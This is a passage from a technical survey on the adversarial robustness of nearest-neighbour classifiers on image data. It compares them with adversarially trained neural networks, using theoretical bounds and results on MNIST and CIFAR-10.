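The bound for spheres does not carry over directly to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set containing one per cent of the data by cutting the input space with a plane across a direction in which the images vary strongly. The mean distance from the images to this set was 6.59. For a convolutional network with a lower error rate, 0.7 per cent, the mean distance to an error was only 1.3. A model with the same accuracy could in principle be much more robust, so the geometry does not make that network's small distances inevitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* also describes the bound as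 unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### How densely the training points must cover the data

The spheres are hard for 1-NN because they have 499 dimensions of their own. Two concentric circles are easy, even if they lie in a plane inside a 500-dimensional space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved a condition that covers both cases. Suppose the data of each class lie on a surface, and let ρ be the shortest distance from the data to the boundary midway between the classes. If every point on each surface has a training point of its own class within

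δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε),

then 1-NN correctly labels every input within ε of the data.

In the proof, an input within ε of its own surface is at least 2ρ − ε from the other surface, because the surfaces are at least 2ρ apart. It is also at most ε + δ from some training point of its own class. The prediction is therefore right if ε + δ ≤ 2ρ − ε, which rearranges to ε ≤ ρ − δ/2. This condition is always sufficient, and for some arrangements of the training points it is also necessary.

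With radii 1 and 1.3, ρ is 0.15, so robustness to changes of length 0.1 requires a training point within 0.1 of every data point. For circles, 32 evenly spaced points on the inner circle and 41 on the outer are enough, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. For spheres in 500 dimensions, the inner sphere alone would need at least 10^500 points. These counts are calculated from the condition. The number of training points needed depends on the intrinsic dimension of the classes and hardly at all on the number of coordinates.

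The same is true of the fixed-separation example. If the noise acts in only 30 of the 10,000 directions, 30 replaces d in the formula. At Δ = 10 and σ = 1, the 1-NN radius is 4.0 instead of 0.35, and the accuracy is 99.8 per cent instead of 61 per cent.

#### A comparison with adversarial training

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared 1-NN with an idealised form of adversarial training, which guarantees correct labels within a distance ρ of each training point and nothing elsewhere. For two parallel flat surfaces of intrinsic dimension ℓ, this form of training needs at least 2^(ℓ/2) times as many training points as 1-NN for the same robustness, or about a thousand times as many at ℓ = 20. The balls of radius ρ around the training points cover little of the space near the surface, whereas Voronoi cells extend far away from it at right angles. An actual network may also label points correctly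 well outside the balls, so the theorem does not show that adversarially trained networks need so much data.

They tested this with two flat squares a distance of 2 apart and 450 training points on a grid. An adversarially trained network became easier to fool as they added coordinates in which the data did not vary, while 1-NN classified every attacked input correctly. If the two squares used the same grid, as the paper's description suggests, the 1-NN boundary lay exactly midway between them, which is the best case for 1-NN. With the least favourable grid placement, the theory guarantees that 1-NN classifies correctly only for perturbations up to 0.75, compared with 1 for the ideal boundary.

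On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that attacks designed for an adversarially trained network, with ℓ∞ changes of 0.5, reduced the network's accuracy to zero, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78 per cent accuracy against the same attacks. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it, but the resulting images did not fool the network. Each classifier therefore looks more robust when tested with attacks designed for the other, and 78 per cent is only an upper limit on the nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy for changes of this size.

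#### Intrinsic dimension and neighbour ranks

Amsaleg and colleagues found in 2017 that attacks on nearest neighbours become more effective as the intrinsic dimension rises, and in 2020 they gave a formula for how the order of neighbours changes. Furon describes the formula and corrects it. Suppose an attacker wants to turn the i-th nearest data point to a query into the j-th nearest, where j is smaller than i, by moving that data point towards the query. The fraction of the distance it has to cover is typically about

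1 − (j/i)^(1/ℓ),

where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension. Moving a point from 100th to second place takes 54 per cent of the distance at ℓ = 5 but only 12 per cent at ℓ = 30. For large ℓ the fraction is roughly ln(i/j)/ℓ, so doubling the intrinsic dimension halves it.

Furon interprets Amsaleg and colleagues' theorem as guaranteeing that any perturbation slightly above this size succeeds. Furon derived the full distribution of the required fraction and found that the guarantee does not hold. In the example, a perturbation of exactly the stated size would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. The distribution closely matched measurements on six collections of vectors, four of them with a billion items each.

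These results concern search, where there are no labels. A new nearest neighbour changes a 1-NN prediction only if it has a different label. High intrinsic dimension therefore makes 1-NN less robust mainly where points of different classes are at similar distances from the input, as on the spheres.

### Overlapping classes

In the cases so far, an input's position has nearly always determined its label. In many problems, though, the same input could carry either label, because the measurements leave something out or because people mislabel some training examples. Wang and colleagues showed in 2018 that, with this overlap between classes, k-NN loses its robustness as the amount of training data approaches infinity.

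Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has the label +1. If η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, η is continuous near x, and the inputs have a density, then for any fixed k the robust radius of k-NN at x tends to zero as the training set grows. A larger training set puts more points in every neighbourhood of x, and some of them have the less likely label. For 1-NN, an attacker only has to move the input into the Voronoi cell of one such point.

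A nearest-neighbour classifier can lose its robustness while staying accurate. Suppose one in ten labels is wrong, at random, everywhere. As the training set grows, the accuracy of 1-NN tends to 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 82 per cent, but its robust accuracy tends to zero for perturbations of any fixed size. Voting among nine neighbours makes patches where the prediction is wrong rare, because at least five of the nine would need the wrong label, which happens at about 0.09 per cent of locations. These patches still become more numerous as the training set grows, and eventually one lies within any given distance of every input.

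Wang and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if k grows at least on the order of √(dn ln n), where n is the number of training points. With that many votes, the share of each label is close to its expected value in every ball containing k training points, not just in a typical one. At all points near x, k-NN then agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always predicts the more likely label. The robust radius of k-NN also approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

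For a training set the size of MNIST (d = 784, n = 60,000), √(dn ln n) is about 23,000, ignoring the theorem's constant. Only about 6,000 training images show any one digit, so a vote among 23,000 neighbours would be useless. Reducing k to one per cent of the training set would take roughly 150 million images. Wang and colleagues also consider this k too high to use in practice, and they leave open whether robustness requires k to grow this fast.

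#### Removing conflicting points

Another proposed remedy edits the training set and then uses ordinary 1-NN. It first keeps each training point whose label matches a confident vote of its neighbours, provided that the votes at all training points within distance r give the same label. It then adds back as many other points as possible without leaving two oppositely labelled points within r of each other.

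Yang and colleagues introduced adversarial pruning, which omits the vote and keeps the largest possible subset of the training data in which points with different labels are at least 2r apart. With two labels, the method links every pair of oppositely labelled points that are less than 2r apart, then deletes the fewest points needed to break all the links. By the triangle-inequality guarantee, every remaining training point then has a robust radius of at least r under 1-NN.

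Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, proved that with unlimited data, plain 1-NN reaches full robust accuracy for every perturbation length below r if the classes are more than 2r apart. Other accurate methods, such as a histogram classifier, which divides the line into cells and takes a vote in each, can fall short of this. In their example, one class lies on the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the other from 0.5 to 1. The empty cell between the classes receives a default label, which puts the boundary at the edge of the first class. The classifier labels every data point correctly, but its robust accuracy at perturbation length 0.1 is only 80 per cent.

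For overlapping classes, they proved that pruning followed by 1-NN approaches the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can have at length r. This is a better target than the Bayes-optimal classifier, which Wang and colleagues aimed for, because that classifier can itself be fragile. If every input has a point within r where the other label is more likely, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a robust accuracy of zero. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust accuracy of 50 per cent when the labels are equally common.

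Pruning does not help with the fixed-separation clusters or the concentric spheres, where 1-NN fails because the training set covers too little of the data. With a million training points per sphere, the closest pair with different labels would still be more than 1 apart, while r can be at most 0.15. No pair conflicts, so the method removes no points, and 1-NN still mislabels the outer sphere. The spheres satisfy the separation condition of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, which guarantees robustness as the training set grows to infinity, but approaching that limit would take far more points than any training set could contain.

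### The best possible rates, and the cost of fitting every label

1-NN might do poorly because of the rule itself or because the problem is hard. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) examine the second possibility by deriving how quickly the best classifier can improve with more data. They assume that inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with no empty regions and that η varies smoothly. They measure excess error, which is the error under perturbations of length up to r minus the lowest error possible without perturbation.

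They first show that, up to a factor of two, the excess error equals the classifier's ordinary excess error plus the probability that an input lies within r of a change in the classifier's prediction. That probability depends on the boundary's shape and on where the data are.

The best achievable rate then has a term that falls with the number of training points and a term that depends only on r. The rate also depends on a smoothness β and a margin exponent α, where the share of inputs with η within t of one half is at most of order t^α. When α and β are both 1, the excess error of the best method in the worst case is of order

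n^(−2/(d+2)) + r.

Halving the first term takes 64 times as many training points at d = 10, and about 2 × 10^15 times as many at d = 100. In the worst case, this growth applies to every classifier, including neural networks. The second term remains even if the distribution is fully known. Both conclusions assume that the data fill the cube. Data in well-separated clusters or on surfaces of low intrinsic dimension can be much easier to classify.

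The derivation of the second term also shows why 1-NN is poorly suited to overlapping classes. Suppose the more likely label changes inside a small pocket of width h. A classifier can ignore the pocket, which adds ordinary error of order h^(β+1), or follow it, which lets an attacker change predictions near its edges and adds error of order r. Ignoring the pocket adds less error when h is below about r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, a robust classifier should smooth over pockets up to about 0.1 wide, ten times the length of the perturbation. 1-NN does no smoothing, and it creates extra pockets around single training points that happen to have the less likely label.

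Zhang and colleagues obtain the best rate with a method that fits a low-degree polynomial in each cell of a grid and makes the cells wide enough to remove such pockets. A method with the best ordinary rate can have a worse rate than necessary under attack. They also cite a 2026 result by Peng and Yang that exact interpolation, a fit through every training observation, can be suboptimal under attack even when the perturbations are small. That result concerns regression, which predicts numbers instead of labels, so it applies to 1-NN only by analogy. If the analogy holds, it also counts against neural networks trained until they fit every label.

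The damage done by fitting a mislabelled training point depends on how the classifier fits it. Suppose a cluster with σ = 1 in 10,000 dimensions contains 1,000 training points, one of them mislabelled. The mislabelled point is about 141 from a typical input, and the nearest correctly labelled point is only about 3 closer. An attacker can make the mislabelled point the nearest by moving the input about 4 in the direction from the cluster's centre to that point. One wrong label in a thousand therefore reduces the 1-NN radius from about 58 to about 4.

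A linear score can fit the same wrong label while changing much more slowly. The score can be 1 at the cluster's centre and fall steadily to −1 at the mislabelled point, which is 100 away. The other training points have almost no component in that direction, so their scores stay within about 0.1 of 1. The classifier then gives all 1,000 points their training labels, and an attacker has to move a typical input by about 50 to make the score negative. If 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the same construction reduces that distance to about 5, compared with about 0.9 for 1-NN on the inputs it labels correctly. These figures are calculated and assume many more dimensions than wrong labels, so that each wrong label has its own direction.

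## Measurements on image datasets

In common image datasets, images with different labels are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at the usual attack sizes. 1-NN on raw pixels achieves only part of that robustness, because it mislabels many photographs. Some published figures also put its robustness higher than it can be.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes of photographs from ImageNet). For every training image and every test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, using exact search and ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the smallest distance in each data set, and its last column is calculated.

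| Data set | Usual attack size (ℓ∞) | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Half the training distance ÷ attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The relevant distance is half the separation between two images with different labels, because an attacker can start from either image. If the images are less than two attack sizes apart, their midpoint is within reach of both. A classifier can give the midpoint only one label, so it cannot be robust at both images. In all four data sets, images with different labels are at least two attack sizes apart, and the ratio of separation to attack size is smallest for SVHN. The figures exclude a few faulty images, such as a house number that appears twice in SVHN, once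 labelled 1 and once labelled 5.

Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly under all perturbations shorter than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, measuring the distance to every image the class could contain. 1-NN uses only the training images, so it matches this classifier only with unlimited data. The measurements also cover only the images in each data set, and rarer images from different classes may be closer together.

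Networks can represent such a classifier, at least for a given set of images. When Yang and colleagues included the test images in training, robust accuracy on those images was at least 99.9 per cent for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The main difficulty was getting robustness to generalise to new images. A network adversarially trained on only the CIFAR-10 training images had a robust accuracy of 93 per cent on those images but only 44 per cent on the test images.

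1-NN has the same problem. It is robust at training images if the classes are far enough apart in ℓ2, but its robustness at a test image also depends on the distance to the nearest training image with the right label.

A large ℓ∞ separation does not guarantee a large ℓ2 separation. Two CIFAR-10 images that are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ could differ in a single value, and would then also be 0.212 apart in ℓ2. The triangle inequality would guarantee that a Euclidean 1-NN prediction at such a training image stays the same only for changes with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.106, whereas shifting every value by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The measured ℓ∞ distances therefore show that a robust classifier can exist, but not that Euclidean 1-NN is robust.

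### Ordinary networks on MNIST

The gap in robustness between 1-NN and ordinarily trained networks depends on the network. On MNIST, with each pixel shifted by up to 0.1, Wang and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 73 per cent for 1-NN and at most 18 per cent for their network. Yang and colleagues tested two ordinarily trained networks at the same limit. The smaller one, which had the same number and kinds of layers as the network of Wang and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 60 per cent. The larger one, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, reached 86 per cent, which is higher than the result for 1-NN.

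Part of the difference may come from the attack. Yang and colleagues used only ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. A second attack led them to similar conclusions, but a stronger one might find enough extra errors in the larger network to put 1-NN ahead. Even so, the lead of more than 50 points in the original comparison does not hold for ordinary networks in general.

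On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network that labelled 94 per cent of unaltered test images correctly had a robust accuracy of zero against shifts of 0.031.

### Comparing 1-NN with TRADES

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, it minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's output, L is a loss and x′ ranges over all inputs within the allowed distance of x. The first term rewards the correct label. The second penalises any difference between the output at x and the output at the worst nearby input, so a boundary close to x raises the loss even if x itself has the right label. The parameter β sets how much this penalty counts.

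TRADES makes the output change more slowly around each image. Yang and colleagues estimated that the output of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network could change by 426 per unit of ℓ∞ change in the input, averaged over the test images. TRADES with β = 6 reduced this to 13. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 49 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94 to 84 per cent. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised robust accuracy to 52 per cent.

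Hagai and Weiss compared 1-NN with TRADES-trained ResNet18s on 135 two-label problems, one for each pair of classes within CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The perturbation limits were 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 8.4 in ℓ2 for the other two datasets. In both cases, the ℓ2 limit is √d times the ℓ∞ limit.

TRADES was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations in two ways, with the recommended settings and with settings tuned separately for each problem. For CIFAR-10, tuning meant trying 600 combinations of settings and keeping the one with the highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy. A third version was trained against perturbations in both norms. The table gives percentages on test images, averaged over the 45 CIFAR-10 problems. The last row is calculated.

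| Classifier | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | ℓ2 limit 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75 | 59 | 53 |
| Ordinary training | 86 | 32 | 13 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 74 | 53 | 36 |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95 | 59 | 14 |
| TRADES, tuned | 93 | 73 | 28 |
| TRADES, both norms | 94 | 73 | 29 |
| Same label for every image | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Tuned TRADES had clearly higher robust accuracy than 1-NN under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained against, but clearly lower under the ℓ2 attack. On the training images, 1-NN had a robust accuracy of 100 per cent in both norms, while tuned TRADES had 75 per cent in ℓ∞ and 29 per cent in ℓ2. TRADES took about two hours to train on one CIFAR-10 problem, whereas building the search index for 1-NN took a third of a second.

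Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarial training still falls short of the robustness of 1-NN. The last row of the table weakens this conclusion. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent at any perturbation size. At the ℓ2 limit, 1-NN beats this constant classifier by only three points, and every network does worse than the constant classifier. On the average of the two norms, Hagai and Weiss's overall measure, 1-NN scores 56 per cent and tuned TRADES 51 per cent, both close to the constant classifier's 50.

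The same effect may explain why networks appear more robust when ordinary training is stopped early. Stopping early reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 86 to 74 per cent but raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 13 to 36 per cent. Some of these networks may have given nearly all images the same label, which would make them hard to attack but useless as classifiers.

#### The effect of low accuracy on unaltered images

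On the CIFAR-10 pairs, 1-NN has an accuracy of 75 per cent on unaltered images, so its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, however far its boundaries are from the images it labels correctly.

Another measure is the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack, estimated by dividing average accuracy under attack by average accuracy on unaltered images. Under the ℓ∞ attack, this share is 78 per cent for 1-NN and 79 per cent for tuned TRADES, so nearly all of the TRADES lead in that norm comes from labelling more unaltered images correctly. Under the ℓ2 attack, the share is 71 per cent for 1-NN, 30 per cent for tuned TRADES and 16 per cent for ordinary training.

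This second measure has the opposite bias. The images that 1-NN labels correctly are probably easier than average, and a classifier that always gives the same label would score 100 per cent. Both measures mix the effect of distance to the boundary with the effect of which images are counted. A fairer test would compare the robust radii of 1-NN and the network on images that both label correctly.

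The inaccuracy of 1-NN is a bigger problem with ten classes. Wang and colleagues left CIFAR-10 and ImageNet out of their comparison with neural networks because they considered 1-NN too inaccurate on those datasets.

#### How reliable the network figures are

For most of the network evaluations, Hagai and Weiss used a single attack, APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. They had first tried attacks from two other software packages and found them no more effective. Still, the networks' true robust accuracies may be lower than those in the table, which would increase 1-NN's lead.

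The ordinary networks are also a weak baseline because some of them were probably poorly trained. They labelled 86 per cent of unaltered images correctly, against 95 per cent for the TRADES networks, although adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) reports 97 per cent for the same kind of network on one CIFAR-10 pair. The ordinary networks' robust accuracy of 13 per cent may therefore be weak evidence about well-trained ones.

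### Limits that apply to every classifier

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results seem to favour 1-NN much more strongly. At the ℓ2 limit of 8.4, the reported robust accuracy on MNIST test images was 85 per cent for 1-NN and less than 1 per cent for tuned TRADES. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 71 and 2 per cent. On MNIST training images, 1-NN reached 99 per cent. These numbers need checking, because 8.4 is a very large change for an MNIST image, enough to erase any digit whose squared pixel values add up to less than 71.

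Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can have on a given set of images with two labels. Their method uses the midpoint argument:

1. Link every pair of images that have different labels and are no more than twice the attack size apart.
2. Choose as many linked pairs as possible without using any image twice.
3. Count one error for each chosen pair, because no classifier can be robust at both of its images.

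Dividing the number of chosen pairs by the number of images gives a lower bound on the error rate under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that, for two labels, some classifier achieves this bound. For example, if 1,000 images with two labels contain 100 chosen pairs, the best possible robust accuracy is 90 per cent.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes. An altered image may then be within reach of images from three or more classes, and the label a classifier gives it can match at most one of them. The extended method therefore links groups of images, not just pairs, and finds the lowest possible error by linear programming.

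Bhagoji and colleagues applied their method to two classes each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. They also trained networks adversarially in ℓ2. At larger attack sizes, the networks made more errors than the bound requires, so they did not fully use the separation between the classes. Training no longer converged above an attack size of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

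The ℓ2 limits that Hagai and Weiss chose, 8.4 and 1.74, are above all of these sizes. This partly explains why training TRADES in both norms did not help, since a network trained towards an impossible target can lose robustness it could otherwise have had. On MNIST, the version trained in both norms had a robust accuracy of only 4 per cent in ℓ2 and 6 per cent in ℓ∞, while the version tuned in ℓ∞ alone had 97 per cent in ℓ∞.

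#### Why the MNIST figures cannot be right

Moving a training image onto the nearest training image with the other label always flips the 1-NN prediction, so the robust radius at a training image is at most the distance between the two. The midpoint argument gives a stricter test. If 99 per cent of the training images were robust at length 8.4, nearly every pair of images with different labels would have to be more than 16.8 apart, a squared distance above 282.

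No classifier can have a robust accuracy of 99 per cent on MNIST at this limit, because the images are too dark to be far enough apart. The average brightness of a training pixel is about 0.13, so the 784 values in an image add up to about 102 on average. Since brightness lies between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two pixels is never more than the sum of their brightnesses. The squared distance between two images is therefore at most about 205 on average, well short of the required 282.

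The figures for the test images are also inconsistent. Every change within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 has an ℓ2 length of at most 8.4 and is therefore also within the ℓ2 limit, so a classifier's robust accuracy cannot be higher at the ℓ2 limit than at the ℓ∞ limit. Hagai and Weiss report 85 per cent for ℓ2 and 79 per cent for ℓ∞. Each average covers 4,500 test images, too many for chance to explain a difference of six points.

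An independent measurement by Wang and colleagues supports this result. For the digits 0 and 8, they found that the mean 1-NN radius on correctly labelled test images is at most 2.49. Since a radius cannot be negative, this mean implies that at most 30 per cent of those images have a radius above 8.4.

Hagai and Weiss describe their robust accuracies for 1-NN as exact, but the calculation must have missed many successful perturbations on MNIST. The same error may have inflated the CIFAR-10 results (53 per cent in ℓ2 and 59 per cent in ℓ∞), even though they pass the consistency check, so the 53 per cent is safest treated as an upper limit. If the true figure is more than three points lower, 1-NN does worse than a classifier that always gives the same label.

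### Publicly available robust networks

In a second experiment, Hagai and Weiss tested 69 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. These were all the available CIFAR-10 networks built for the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Some were trained on extra data, in one case 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. 1-NN was less robust than these networks on test images in ℓ∞, but more robust than almost all of them at the ℓ2 limit of 1.74. One had a robust accuracy below 5 per cent at that limit.

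For a classifier, the ℓ2 perturbations are very different from those in training, although Hagai and Weiss call them only slightly different and the changed images look almost identical to the originals. An ℓ2 limit of 1.74 lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, a change of length √3, or about 1.73, while the ℓ∞ limit allows no value to change by more than about 0.03. In 3,072 dimensions, the set of allowed ℓ2 changes contains the set of allowed ℓ∞ changes and has about 10^966 times its volume, ignoring the limits on brightness. RobustBench's own ℓ2 ranking uses a limit of 0.5, less than a third of 1.74.

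The experiment still supports the narrower claim that robustness learned in one norm does not necessarily carry over to large perturbations in another. A 1-NN rule is not trained for robustness in any particular norm, although its use of Euclidean distance makes it more sensitive to some perturbations than to others.

Adversarial training remains the standard way to make image networks robust. According to Hagai and Weiss, it can reach over 60 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, and over 70 per cent with extra training data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied 18 networks of varying robustness, including a 2023 network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They say the leading methods add images from diffusion models or penalties such as the one in TRADES. Even these networks fail on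 more than a quarter of test images under changes that people barely notice.

### Do high-dimensional class regions cause fragility?

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are fragile because the set of inputs they assign to each class has too many dimensions. For the class "cat", for example, they consider all inputs that a network labels "cat" with over 90 per cent confidence. They argue that if this region extends in nearly every direction of the input space, it will pass close to almost any image, including pictures of dogs. This explanation concerns the whole input space, whereas other explanations of small margins concern the boundary near the training data.

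To sample a region, they start from an image of random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient until the network's confidence in the chosen class passes 90 per cent. From many such samples, they compute the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of input values and the λs are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. If the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is m.

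For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of zero, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real photographs in one class, it was about 10. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where the ratio was over 130,000 for a network and about 20 for photographs. The gap also appeared in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its regions for meaningful descriptions had about the same participation ratio as its region for a string of random letters.

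Among the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Samples from the ordinary network's regions looked like noise. For the most robust networks, a few samples from the regions with the lowest ratios were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

#### Dimension and size

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random input to the ellipsoid is approximately

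(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it shrinks as d grows. The second term depends on the ellipsoid's size.

We can test the argument with 1-NN. Each of its class regions consists of Voronoi cells, and every cell contains a small ball around its training point, provided no identical point has another label. The regions therefore have all 3,072 dimensions, so the first term is zero and the distance depends only on R. In this model, a region with R = 15 is typically 7.6 from a random input, while one with R = 22 is typically 0.6 away. Dimension alone cannot explain this difference, because both regions have the same dimension.

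The 1-NN class regions are also full-dimensional in the cluster model, yet with σ = 1 and 10,000 dimensions, an input must typically move a distance of 50 to leave the correct region. Robustness requires full-dimensional regions, because a classifier that is robust at an image gives the same label to an entire ball around it. People also recognise a cat after any change of 8/255 per value, so the set of inputs that people call cats must be full-dimensional too. The participation ratio of about 10 describes only the photographs, not this whole set.

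#### What the participation ratio measures

The participation ratio depends on how evenly the samples' variance is spread across directions, so it can be low even for a full-dimensional region. For example, a set of small balls around photographs is full-dimensional, but the balls add little variance compared with the differences between the photographs. The hypothesis therefore makes more sense as a claim about how widely a region spreads than about its dimension.

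However, the measured ratio also depends on the sampling method. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. By a standard approximation for finite samples, a million samples of it, the most that Salvatore and colleagues used, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, which is almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. If a small change is enough to make a network confident in any class, the sampling stops near its starting point and the samples keep the variation of the noise. A high ratio could therefore be a result of fragility rather than its cause.

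The distances Salvatore and colleagues measured fit this interpretation. Samples from regions with the highest ratios had moved the least from the starting noise, and those from regions with the lowest ratios had moved the farthest. They take this as evidence that high-dimensional regions are closer to every input, but the same pattern would appear if short paths preserved more of the noise. They also found that networks with regions far from noise have regions far from real photographs, so distance from noise gives some information about robustness, regardless of the direction of causation.

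The ratio would probably be near its maximum for 1-NN too, even where 1-NN has a large robust radius. Moving a noise image to the nearest input with a chosen 1-NN label changes it mainly along the directions between a limited number of training images, so the noise in the other directions would remain.

One of the networks, with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, is a partial exception to the trend. Its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Its region for frogs was almost as spread out as the ordinary network's regions, although this network was far more robust overall.

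## Nearest-neighbour rules applied to learned features

1-NN on raw pixels mislabels many photographs, because pictures of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel. The hidden layers of a trained network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, that are usually similar for images of the same class. One can therefore freeze the network, store the features of every training image, and give a new image the label of its nearest neighbour in feature space. This rule is usually much more accurate on photographs than 1-NN on raw pixels. Its robustness depends on the network, because an attacker changes pixels and the network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features.

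### From feature distances to input distances

Let f(x) be the features of an input x, and suppose the features never move more than L times as far as the input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. If the prediction survives every feature change shorter than R, it survives every input change shorter than R/L, because an input change of length t moves the features by at most Lt. By the triangle-inequality guarantee, R is at least half the lead, the distance from f(x) to the nearest wrong-class features minus the distance to the nearest right-class ones. The robust radius in input space is therefore at least

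lead / (2L).

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, proved the case L = 1. They also measured how strongly several MNIST networks stretch very small changes at the third convolutional layer, averaged over a thousand test images. The largest stretch was 26.2 for an ordinarily trained network and 1.8 for an adversarially trained one. With a lead of 10, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 for the first and 2.8 for the second. These radii are only illustrative, because the stretch can be larger a short distance from an image than at the image itself.

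A low stretch is hard to interpret without the lead, because rescaling the features changes both by the same factor. An adversarially trained autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, had a stretch of only 0.29. But the perturbations that fooled k-NN on its features had an average size of 3.02, about the same as the 3.04 for the adversarially trained classifier.

The inequality also means that features cannot improve the guarantee at training images. If a training image is a distance D from the nearest training image with another label, the features of the two images are at most LD apart, so the guarantee is at most D/2, which 1-NN on pixels already provides. Features can improve the guarantee at a new input only by bringing it closer to training points of its own class without bringing the classes together to the same extent.

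In the cluster model, the guaranteed radius depends heavily on which features f keeps. Take 16 clusters, eight per label, with orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions and σ = 1. Suppose f keeps only the components of an input along the 16 centres, which gives L = 1. This removes most of the noise, so the typical distance within a cluster falls from 141 to 5.7, while the distance between clusters falls only from 200 to about 141. The guaranteed radius therefore rises from 29 to about 68. If f instead keeps only the component along the line between the two class means, L is still 1, but the two labels are only about 50 apart and the guaranteed radius is about 25. These values are calculated, and the nearest-neighbour rule is the same throughout. The second set of features has the same weakness as the network that averages clusters.

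Trained features can also lower the guaranteed radius while raising accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner trained an autoencoder on MNIST whose encoding layers had L = 1, and applied 1-NN at each layer. Accuracy rose from 96.8 per cent on pixels to 97.5 per cent at the deepest layer, but the average guaranteed radius fell from 0.96 to 0.39, and the share of test images with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 fell from 81 to 27 per cent. The encoder did not preserve distances, so images of different classes moved closer together from layer to layer. The true radii may be much larger than the guaranteed ones. At the first layer, the guaranteed radius averaged 0.86, while the perturbations their attack found averaged 1.82.

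### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel proposed deep k-nearest neighbours in 2018. Their method finds the nearest training images at every layer of a network and combines their labels to make a prediction. It also computes a credibility score by counting the neighbours whose labels disagree with the prediction and comparing this count with those for a held-out set of ordinary images. An adversarial image should have many disagreeing neighbours and so low credibility. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, an attacker who knew how the method worked had little success.

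Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the method for MNIST with 75 neighbours at each of four layers and tested it with a stronger attack. The method labelled 98.83 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. With pixel shifts of up to 0.2, accuracy was 88.91 per cent under the original attack but 17.44 per cent under theirs. With shifts of up to 0.3, their attack reduced accuracy to zero. In one example they show, the method mistook an altered 6 for a 5. The image's neighbours at the first layer were still mostly 6s, but almost all of those at the last layer were 5s.

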